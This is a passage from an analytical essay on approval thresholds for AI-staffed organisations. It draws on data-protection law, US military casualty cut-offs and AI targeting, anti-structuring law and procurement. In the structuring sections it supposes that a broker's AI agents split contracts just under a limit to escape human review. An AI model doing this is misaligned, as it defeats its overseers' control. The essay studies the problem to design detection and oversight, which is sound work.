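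A limit on the total would also produce false alarms, because an ordinary price rise at a large firm easily costs its customers more than $200,000. Customers who see a price before they buy and can go elsewhere have accepted it in a way that the residents never accepted the lorries. The broker could therefore leave out advertised prices and count fees that customers discover only on the bill, billing errors, and increases for customers who cannot leave. American courts already add up small losses in class actions, in which many people sue together over the same harm, but only after it has happened.

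### When a signature takes a decision outside the rule

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and people have long argued about this limit. If a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, the bank can avoid the rule by having a clerk click "confirm" and saying that a person decided. The applicant then loses the protection, although the clerk changed neither the decision nor the reason for it.

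California's draft rules came closer to this position than its final ones. The CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) would have covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer mainly relied on. The final version covers only technology that a business uses to decide "without human involvement", as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. A business that adds a qualified reviewer therefore no longer has to give notice, offer an opt-out or appeal, or arrange any further review.

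Regulators reply that human involvement has to be meaningful. The 2018 European guidelines warn that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils, advises that review must be "more than a token gesture". Legislators have since written similar requirements into law. The British act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". In California, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Colorado requires a trained reviewer who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output".

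These tests are demanding on paper, but an outsider can check some parts much more easily than others. An organisation chart shows whether a reviewer has authority and a training record shows whether they took a course, but neither shows whether they thought about the case. An officer who signs 400 rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which suggests that the review is nominal. A high agreement rate is harder to interpret, because an officer who agrees with the agent 99 times in 100 may be rubber-stamping or may be supervising a very accurate agent. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flawed cases, which would help to distinguish the two. Assuming that reviewers look carefully would be risky, since there is good evidence that many approve without looking.

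Britain sets a lower standard for its intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An agent that sent an officer 10,000 proposals a day and went ahead with any the officer didn't block would arguably meet that standard. An approval rule should never treat silence as consent in this way.

Another solution is to apply the rule whether or not a person takes part in the decision. Under OMB's memorandum, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Colorado comes close, because it has no general exclusion for decisions that people review. The law firm ZwillGen thinks a company might still argue that its system does not materially influence the outcome if a reviewer examines every output along with the inputs and then uses independent judgement. That loophole is more tolerable than California's,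 because the company would have to show that the person really did this review.

A rule for an AI-staffed organisation can borrow these laws' definitions of a serious decision, but not their condition that the decision be solely automated. An approval rule is meant to involve a person, so it can't stop applying once someone has signed. The phrase "materially influence" doesn't help much either, because agents influence nearly everything such an organisation does. The broker's rule should depend only on the effect on other people, and the broker's officers should have to record the evidence they examined before approving.

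## Use of force: casualty estimates and who may approve a strike

The US military uses the predicted number of civilian casualties to decide how senior the person approving a strike must be. This prediction is part of collateral damage estimation, which estimates how many civilians an attack on a military target will hurt and what civilian property it will damage. A local commander can usually approve a strike that seems to endanger no civilians, while the decision on one that may hurt many can go as high as the president. Singapore's framework for AI agents does not link the approver's seniority to predicted harm.

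### Five levels of estimation

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, set out the method in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction the Pentagon released under freedom-of-information law. The current version dates from July 2024, according to a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), so some details may have changed. Analysts qualify to use the method after five days of training.

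For each weapon, testers work out a radius within which the danger to bystanders is unacceptable. An analyst draws a circle of that radius around the target and checks it for homes, schools or anything else civilian. If there is nothing, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which normally assumes a more careful attack with a smaller radius.

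| Level | What the analyst adds | What makes the estimate low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmation of the target's identity; a search for civilians and chemical hazards | Nothing civilian within a radius that covers almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The assumption that the weapon is precision-guided | Nothing civilian within the radius for guided weapons |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | Nothing civilian within that weapon's radius |
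| 4 | The strength of nearby buildings, and usually a fuze that bursts the warhead underground or inside the target | No civilian building within the reduced radius |
| 5 | The number of people likely to be hurt by day, by night and during events such as festivals | An estimate no higher than a set limit |

At the first three levels, the danger is acceptable if someone standing unprotected on open ground would have a less than 10 per cent chance of serious injury. At level 4, the limit is less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings, because the method assumes that civilians are indoors and that collapsing walls are the main danger to them. Before level 5, the analyst can also move the aim point or take account of a wall that would shield a neighbouring house. Some targets need a level 5 analysis however small the radius, including sites with both military and civilian uses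 and sites where the enemy is holding human shields.

This sequence saves effort, because most of the analysis goes to strikes that fail the quick tests. It also makes planners look for a safer version of the attack before asking a superior to accept the dangerous one. An approval rule for agents could do the same. The freight broker's agents, for example, could check whether insurance would bring the possible loss on a $3 million cargo below the limit before asking an officer to let them accept liability for it.

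### How the estimate decides who approves

At level 5 the analyst calculates a casualty estimate for each building or open area affected:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. For a building, it is generally 1.0 if any part lies in the inner half of the weapon's radius and 0.25 if the building is only in the outer half.

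Suppose a block of flats near the target has 30,000 square feet of floor space, of which 40 per cent, or 12,000 square feet, lies in the outer half of the radius. If the regional tables give two people per 1,000 square feet by day and six by night, the estimate is 12 × 2 × 0.25 = 6 casualties by day and 18 by night. If the edge of the block were in the inner half, the factor would be 1.0 instead of 0.25, and the estimates would rise to 24 and 72. Moving the aim point a few metres can therefore change the estimate fourfold, even though the real danger changes gradually.

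The analyst compares the total with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a more senior person must approve the strike. With a cut-off of 10, this strike would be rated "5 Low" with the restriction "day attack only". If both estimates exceeded 10, it would be rated "5 High" and need approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless orders had delegated that power.

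A strike is also referred upwards if the target is "sensitive" because the political consequences could be serious or the weapon's effects might cross a border. The military thus combines a casualty threshold with a list of circumstances that require referral whatever the casualty estimate.

The cut-off determines who must approve a strike, but it is not a legal limit. Whoever approves it must still apply the law of war's test of proportionality, which covers every strike and requires that the expected harm to civilians not be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage" of the attack. An attack expected to hurt eight civilians to destroy one parked lorry may well be illegal, even though it is below a cut-off of 10. An attack expected to hurt 15 to stop a missile launch against a city may be lawful, though it would need more senior approval.

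### How the number has changed from war to war

The best-known cut-off comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst quoted in Business Insider's *the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians*, said a strike on Saddam Hussein could go ahead if planners expected up to 29 civilian deaths. If they expected 30 or more, President Bush or Defense Secretary Rumsfeld had to approve it.

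In 2016, officials described a lower and more variable limit for the air campaign against Islamic State. They told Military Times (2016) that the rules in several areas allowed up to 10 civilian casualties, depending on the time, the place and the target's value. The riskiest missions needed White House approval. These rules were still looser than before, and accompanied a more aggressive strategy.

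The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski, a former adviser on human rights to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for such a number because setting one forces officials to discuss, before a campaign starts, what harm they will accept. The opposing argument is that a fixed number can block a lawful and important strike. According to Defense Daily, Lloyd Austin, later defense secretary, was known as a general for giving commanders flexibility when a cut-off restricted them.

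### Limits and review times in Gaza

The war in Gaza shows how quickly a limit on civilian casualties can change. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel's military leaders issued an order on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, letting mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier fighting in Gaza, officers often had to expect no civilian harm before they could strike. They could sometimes risk five civilian lives, and rarely ten or more. The newspaper also reported that Israel tightened some rules from November 2023, for instance by halving the number of civilians officers could endanger to hit low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat.

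In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham had reported similar limits in the Israeli magazine +972. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. They also described Lavender, an AI system that they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days.

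The officers said the army knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong, which would be 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of these mistakes, since a wrongly identified man passes the check. In the formula for the value of a review, the chance of error was high, the possible loss was a family's lives, and the catch rate was probably close to zero.

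The Israeli military disputes much of this. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts must check each target independently and that it does not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules changed after 7 October, but maintained that its forces had acted lawfully. The evidence for the change in the limits is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 20-second reviews, which depends on anonymous accounts that may not describe practice across the whole army.

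The New York Times also reported an order of 8 October that capped the total number of civilians strikes could endanger at 500 a day. Officers removed the cap two days later. A cap on the total addresses a gap in the American method of estimating casualties separately for each target. With a cut-off of 10, local commanders could approve 100 strikes expected to hurt nine civilians each, 900 in all, without asking anyone more senior.

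### What the estimates leave out

The Joint Chiefs warn commanders that an estimate is not an exact science and that nobody should present it as a precise "casualty count". The method leaves out several kinds of harm:

- people who happen to be passing, on foot or by car, whose presence nobody could predict;
- weapons that malfunction or miss in unexpected ways;
- secondary explosions, for instance when a bomb sets off stored ammunition;
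- most fire from tanks, helicopters and aircraft guns, for which the method is not required.

Crews and observers may also make a quick estimate in the field, often by voice, when a target will soon disappear. The instruction calls this a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk.

The method's most serious omission is the risk of misidentifying the target. Before casualties are estimated, someone must positively identify the target, and the method then assumes that the identification is correct. Yet according to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. If an analyst mistakes a wedding party for a group of fighters, the people in the party count as the target and are left out of the casualty estimate. The estimate may then be zero, in which case the strike will need no senior approval.

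In 2014 the legal scholar Gregory McNeal published US military figures on the causes of civilian casualty incidents. Failed identification accounted for 70 per cent and weapon malfunctions for 22 per cent. Only 8 per cent followed a deliberate decision that the target was worth the expected civilian harm. A casualty cut-off sends only these deliberate decisions to a superior, so even a superior with perfect judgement could have prevented only about one incident in twelve. The figures somewhat understate the cut-off's effect because they exclude strikes that a superior refused. They also cover only incidents that the military recognised.

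Few published studies compare predicted with actual casualties, largely because the predictions are usually secret. The nearest substitute is a comparison of official counts with deaths found on the ground. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 air strike sites in northern Iraq for a 2017 New York Times investigation. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes in their sample killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The sample covered only part of Iraq, but sampling alone would be unlikely to explain so large a gap. The gap also makes official records a poor basis for improving the estimates, because a strike that killed civilians but was recorded as harmless looks like a correct prediction.

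According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon replies that its process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with data from weapons tests and past strikes. Another Defense Daily article quotes the argument that recalibration would free commanders to strike if the method overestimates casualties in some situations, and would save lives if it underestimates them.

In a military unit staffed by AI agents, an agent could work through all five levels of the estimate in moments, but any error in identifying the target would carry through all of them. Human reviewers should therefore spend much of their time checking the target's identity, even when the estimate is zero. If they reviewed only strikes with estimates above a cut-off, they could miss misidentified targets below it, and misidentification is the most common cause of civilian harm.

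### When a limit becomes a permission

A cut-off is supposed to make people seek approval for strikes above it, but they may read it as the amount of harm they are allowed to do. Garlasco said that under the Iraq rule, killing up to 29 people in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem". The law required planners to weigh those deaths against the value of the target, and the cut-off may have made it easier to skip that step. The New York Times quoted a similar worry about Israel's daily cap, that officers might treat 500 as a quota to reach.

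Approval above the cut-off can also become routine. According to a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn, cited by Business Insider, officials almost always approved strikes on important Iraqi targets that were expected to kill that many civilians. Commanders may have forwarded only strong cases, but Human Rights Watch found in 2003 that none of the 50 acknowledged air strikes on Iraqi leaders had killed the intended person. The cut-off was based only on expected civilian deaths, but approvers also needed to know how likely a strike was to kill its target.

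Who sets the casualty cut-off matters as much as who approves exceptions to it. Under the 2015 instruction, the president or the defense secretary sets the cut-off for each operation, and regional commanders may set their own if neither has done so. It makes sense for the people above the approvers to set the limit, for the same reason that the broker's owners should set its officers' thresholds, but this gives little protection when the leaders themselves want more strikes. If leaders had to record the reason for each change, and the limit returned to its earlier value after a fixed period, they would at least have to decide again once the first shock had passed.

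### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The United States used AI in targeting on a much larger scale in its 2026 war with Iran. Palantir's Maven Smart System software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted messages to help staff find targets and plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

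Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, stated that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI "is not making lethal decisions", KTVZ reported. Neither statement specifies how much examination each decision gets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 soldiers using Maven matched the targeting work that 2,000 people did in 2003. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had handled all 1,000 targets of the first day, each target would have received about 14 minutes of one person's time. The real staff was surely larger, and planners had probably studied many fixed sites long before the war, though they could not have done so for new targets that appeared during the fighting.

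One of the first strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026), Lawfare's review of US policy, puts the deaths at more than 150, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children died. Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI contributed to the mistake. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted every target in the campaign as a legitimate military target, while journalists documented destroyed civilian buildings.

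The pressure on reviewers is likely to grow. The Pentagon is developing an agent-based tool to give commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-shaped decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If software produces targets ten times as fast and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention unless someone limits the number of strikes.

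### Cuts to the people who check the results

In 2022, after reports of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted a plan of more than 100 actions to reduce civilian harm. According to Just Security, the plan placed specialist teams in the regional commands and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them.

The Pentagon has since cut most of this staff. The centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, The Intercept (2026) reports, and the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up the assessments. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 per cent of the civilian-harm mission was gone. The team at Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, fell from ten people to one before the command refilled a few posts for the war. In May 2026 the department's inspector general found that the military had stopped funding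 a database for tracking civilian harm, according to The Intercept.

Official doctrine has not moved entirely in the same direction. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announces a revised targeting manual that adds requirements for reducing civilian harm. These requirements may have little effect without people to carry them out.

These cuts weaken the approval system even if every commander follows it, because investigations after a strike are the main way to discover that an estimate was wrong. Large errors may also be so rare that nobody notices a pattern without good records. According to The Advocate, the US air campaign in Yemen in 2025 killed 153 civilians, and two strikes caused most of those deaths.

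### Current policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy, the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, and US officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Cove, an Australian Army site, compares this wording with Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies what evidence the person must see or how long they must have to consider it.

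On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the command's latest deadlines.

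The update will have to define what the directive covers. The directive governs weapon systems, whereas Maven recommends targets, which people then strike with ordinary weapons. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain, from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. That would close a gap similar to the one in the SCHUFA case on credit scores.

The Pentagon also approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger role in selecting targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and cited in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). A blog by the software company SoftwareSeni interprets this to mean that commanders would stop approving strikes in advance and instead supervise strikes that AI initiates, with seconds to veto them. The Pentagon has not released the text, so this reading is uncertain. If it is right, a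 commander's silence would count as consent, and there would be no limit on how many strikes one person could nominally oversee.

### Nuclear launch

Several governments have reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for people, whatever the expected casualties. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US law passed the next month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such a decision. None of these commitments includes a way for other countries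 to verify it.

Reserving the whole category makes sense because the possible loss is almost unlimited and the decisions are extremely rare. But a president who is warned of a missile attack may have ten minutes or less to respond, and will depend on what the warning systems report. The American promise to keep people involved in informing the decision, as well as making it, therefore matters. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five.

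## Splitting transactions to stay under a limit: the law of structuring

A casualty cut-off that applies to each strike separately allows any number of strikes just below it, and every threshold has the same weakness. Suppose the freight broker's agents need an officer's approval for contracts above $200,000. They want $300,000 of lorry space, and the officer may take two days to answer. If they sign two contracts for $150,000 each, they get the same lorries without waiting. Lowering the limit to $100,000 would not help, because the agents could sign four contracts for $75,000 each. It would also give the officers more harmless contracts to review.

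US anti-money-laundering law has dealt with this problem for decades, because criminals with a lot of cash can bank it in small amounts. Lawyers use the term "structuring" for arranging transactions to evade a reporting threshold. The law starts with a fixed number and backs it up with broader, vaguer rules.

### How the rules fit together

Banks must report every cash transaction of more than $10,000 to FinCEN, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. They must also apply aggregation, which means counting several actions as one when testing them against a threshold. Under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of a bank's branches count together, and a weekend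 deposit counts as Monday's. The bank totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day stays below the threshold.

Splitting transactions to evade the report is also a crime, under a law Congress passed in 1986. The regulatory definition, reproduced by the reference site QuickCEN, covers any amount of cash, at any number of banks, over any number of days, if the purpose is to evade the report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

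The table applies these rules to three invented customers.

| Cash deposits | Any deposit over $10,000? | Day's total at one bank over $10,000? | Structuring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop banks its takings as they come in, $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon | No | Yes, so the bank must report if it knows both are the shop's | No |
| A café owner splits $19,800 into $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday to avoid a report | No | No | Yes |
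| A gambler pays $9,500 into each of four banks on one day to avoid a report | No | No | Yes |

Aggregation gives the right result for the shop without anyone needing to know the motive. It misses the café owner, who waits two days, and the gambler, who uses several banks. Only the criminal offence covers them, and it depends on why they acted. If the café owner visits the bank every other day for reasons unrelated to the limit, the same deposits are lawful. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, from a manual for US bank examiners, discusses the same pattern of $9,900 deposits on a Monday and a Wednesday. It advises banks to look into the customer's history and not to assume structuring.

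Even adding up one day's small deposits takes a lot of work, because the bank has to know who made them. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by Congress's auditors, found that banks read the rule differently. Some recorded who was handing over the cash for every transaction, one did so from $500, and others only above $10,000. Investigators also said that large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. One large bank described reports that named more than 750 parties.

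### What the person splitting has to intend

The leading case on intent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, and a week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank guarantees, without filing a report. The casino sent an employee with him to local banks. When he learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, each from a different bank.

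Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, and the government did not claim that his cash was illegal. The Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. At the time, the law punished only people who broke it "willfully", so the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting was a crime. The majority reasoned that splitting is not so obviously wrong that everyone who does it must know it is illegal. For example, a business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

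Before the ruling, investigators had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, prosecutors therefore had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted asked courts to reopen theirs. Congress removed the willfulness requirement within nine months. The government now has to prove only that a person split transactions, knew that banks report large ones, and meant to avoid the report. The business owner in the Court's example now commits a crime, even if she earned the money lawfully and paid tax on it.

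### Seizures of lawful money

The government can also confiscate structured money without a conviction, through civil forfeiture. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined how the US tax agency, the IRS, had used this power. The auditors took a random sample of cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure. They could identify the source of the money in 278 cases, and it was lawful in 252 of them (91 per cent). The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the owners forfeited a total of $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 each.

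The 91 per cent figure may overstate how many people who structure have lawful money, because the IRS probably pursued many drug dealers under other laws. In 141 of 229 interviews, the owner knew about the reporting form and admitted to structuring by deliberately staying under $10,000. The IRS correctly objected that structuring is illegal even when the money is lawful. The auditors complained that the IRS ran the programme to disrupt criminal enterprises but had mostly used it against shops, restaurants and other ordinary businesses.

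Investigators also had little evidence of intent at the time of the seizures. They relied mainly on the pattern of transactions, and 92 per cent of the interviews came after the seizure. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash they could handle, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered them. Some patterns suggested that customers were not trying to evade reports. In 29 per cent of the case documents, the customer had also made transactions above $10,000, which someone determined to avoid reports would not do. In 37 per cent, the bank had added up a day's split transactions and filed a report anyway.

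Few owners contested the seizures. Only one of the 252 took her case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a deadline. Local police had a financial interest in the seizures, since forces that took part could receive up to 80 per cent of the proceeds.

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations that involved civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in 2015. The IRS later wrote to about 1,860 owners explaining how to ask for their money back. In 2019 Congress passed a similar limit in the Taxpayer First Act, which lets the IRS seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or if the structuring was meant to conceal another crime. The offence did not change, so the business owner with $9,500 can still face prosecution.

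### Twenty million reports a year

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. By 2023, an equivalent threshold would have been about $72,880, so the rule had become much stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

Banks and other businesses filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. GAO thinks inflation may have contributed to the rise, and better software for adding up transactions also contributed. A threshold that rose with inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. A $20,000 threshold would have cut it by 65 per cent in 2023.

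Police and other agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of the 167 million reports filed from 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's system. This is a rough measure of use, because an investigator can download thousands of reports without reading them, or read the main details in a list of search results without opening one. Nearly all the agencies that GAO surveyed had used the reports, and 91 per cent considered them important. Agencies search the reports for a suspect's name, so a report can be useful years later even if nobody reads it when it arrives.

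An approval request has no such second use. It fails if an officer does not examine it at the time, although the broker's ordinary log can still serve as a searchable record. Requests also cost more because, unlike cash reports, they hold up the transaction. GAO calculated from FinCEN's estimates that each report costs about $3.40 to file, while some banks put the figure between $10 and $81. The broker pays about $100 for a review, before counting lost business. Letting an approval limit fall in real terms would therefore do more damage than the fall in the cash threshold did.

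Several bills in Congress would raise the cash threshold. The U.S. Senate's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025) would set it at $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 1799* (2026) passed in committee in January 2026 and went to the full House in March. In July its sponsor, Barry Loudermilk, and a Democratic colleague proposed adding the $30,000 threshold to the annual defence bill, according to America's Credit Unions' *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these by early December 2026. Based on GAO's figures, a $30,000 threshold would eliminate well over half of the reports. Most banks want a higher threshold, but an estimated 76 per cent of law enforcement agencies think it would hurt their work.

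FinCEN has lowered the reporting threshold in some places. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. The law lets the Treasury issue such orders for a particular area. The broker's owners could likewise lower the approval limit for one route after a run of frauds there, which would create far fewer approval requests than lowering it everywhere.

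### Reporting what looks suspicious

Since the 1990s, US financial institutions have also had to file suspicious activity reports when they suspect money laundering or other crimes, including when customers seem to have split cash transactions to stay below $10,000. The duty has minimum amounts, generally $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for money services businesses, but it has no fixed time window and doesn't require proof of intent. A bank that notices the café owner's deposits can therefore report them even though they never add up to more than $10,000 in a day.

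Institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Investigators told GAO that the $10,000 rule forces criminals to behave in ways that draw attention, so the threshold produces useful information even about people who avoid it. An estimated 64 per cent of agencies said that suspicious activity reports could have replaced the automatic cash reports with similar efficiency, and seven of 13 banks and credit unions preferred to replace the cash reports entirely. But if Congress abolished the threshold, criminals would have no reason to split their cash, and investigators would lose one of their clearest warning signs.

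Reporting customers on suspicion also produces false alarms. Bank staff said that some customers cancel or split a large transaction when they hear about the form because they dislike giving personal details. The bank must then report them as suspicious, which gives the government more information about them than the form would have.

At the broker, an officer or a separate monitoring system could flag sets of small contracts that look like one large contract. The agents that split contracts should not be responsible for reporting the splitting, just as the law relies on banks, rather than their customers, to report split transactions.

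### Joining steps without a time limit

People often split transactions lawfully to save tax. In *Ratzlaf*, the Supreme Court recalled an 1862 US tax on cheques for $20 or more, which a careful person could avoid by writing two cheques for $10. In more complicated cases, courts can use the step-transaction doctrine to tax separate steps as one transaction when that is what they really are. This removes the advantage of splitting without making it a crime.

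Judges use three tests, none of which has a fixed time window. They can be illustrated with the broker's haulage contract. Instead of committing $1.8 million for three years, the agents might sign a new contract for $150,000 every quarter, always below the $200,000 limit. The 12 contracts would count as one:

- under the binding commitment test, if the first contract obliged the broker to sign the others;
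- under the end result test, if the agents planned from the start to hire the haulier for three years;
- under the mutual interdependence test, if the first contract would have been pointless without the others, for instance because the broker paid for a depot that only three years of traffic could justify.

The binding commitment test is the narrowest. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), the Supreme Court refused to treat a company's distributions of shares in 1961 and 1963 as one transaction, because the company had not committed itself to the second when it made the first. An officer could apply this test by reading the contracts, but the agents could defeat it by leaving later contracts unsigned.

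The other two tests go further, and can apply even when nobody was obliged to take the later step. In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), a federal appeals court treated a merger and a sale of shares six months later as one transaction, because the people who received the shares had meant to sell them all along and would not have agreed to the merger without a way to do so.

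The end result test depends on what the agent intended, and its planning records may be good evidence of that. The mutual interdependence test depends more on whether each step makes economic sense alone, so it still works when nobody knows what the agent intended. But it requires judgement, and a strict reviewer could find that almost everything a business does depends on something else. Courts also disagree about which test to use, which makes the doctrine hard to apply in advance.

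A tax court, like an auditor, looks back at finished steps, but an approval rule has to stop the agents partway. The broker's first $150,000 contract might look harmless when the agents sign it. An officer should review the second as part of a $300,000 commitment and ask how many more the agents expect to sign.

### When software does the splitting

None of the gambler's four banks can see the deposits at the other three, but the broker can log every payment and contract its agents make, whichever account they use. It therefore doesn't have to stop counting at the end of the day. It can't log what another company's agents do, so it could still miss a deal that its own agents split with them. It also has to decide which logged actions belong together.

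Intent is harder to establish than in banking. Suppose the broker trains its agents to arrange haulage quickly. Contracts above $200,000 wait two days for an officer, while smaller ones go through in seconds. The agents learn to write smaller contracts because they are approved faster, and their written reasoning may never mention the limit. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that they meant to evade it. Intent would be easier to prove if an officer had told the agents to avoid approval delays, and a rule against splitting should cover people who give such instructions.

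The broker can, however, give the agents the same task many times in a simulation and change the limit, which no prosecutor can do with a person. If the agents write contracts of about $190,000 when the limit is $200,000, and about $390,000 when it is $400,000, they are responding to the limit. That is enough reason to redesign their incentives, even if it does not settle whether they intend anything.

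The broker usually doesn't need to settle that. Criminal law needs a test of intent because a mistake can send someone to prison or cost them $74,000. If an officer wrongly treats two unrelated contracts as one, the broker loses about $100 and perhaps two days. The rule can therefore combine contracts based on their effects, regardless of their purpose, and the officer can hear any innocent explanation before deciding. Intent should matter more when the broker decides what to do afterwards, such as whether to withdraw an agent's permissions, because an agent that deliberately hides a large commitment may be hiding other things.

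## Contract splitting in public procurement and how it is measured

Public purchasing law also groups contracts by their effect, and economists have measured how people respond. Most governments let officials make small purchases quickly but require open competition for large ones. The contract's value determines the procedure, so an official who wants to save time or favour a supplier has a reason to keep the value low.

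The main dividing line in the United States is the simplified acquisition threshold. Below it, an official can ask suppliers for informal quotations and choose between them. Above it, the official must normally write an evaluation plan, have a team score formal proposals and negotiate with the best-rated bidders, and losing firms can protest. *Rules versus discretion in public procurement* (Carril, 2021) estimates that the full procedure costs the two sides an average of $12,800 per contract. If the threshold is $100,000, an office that planned to spend $105,000 can avoid that cost by buying $5,000 less.

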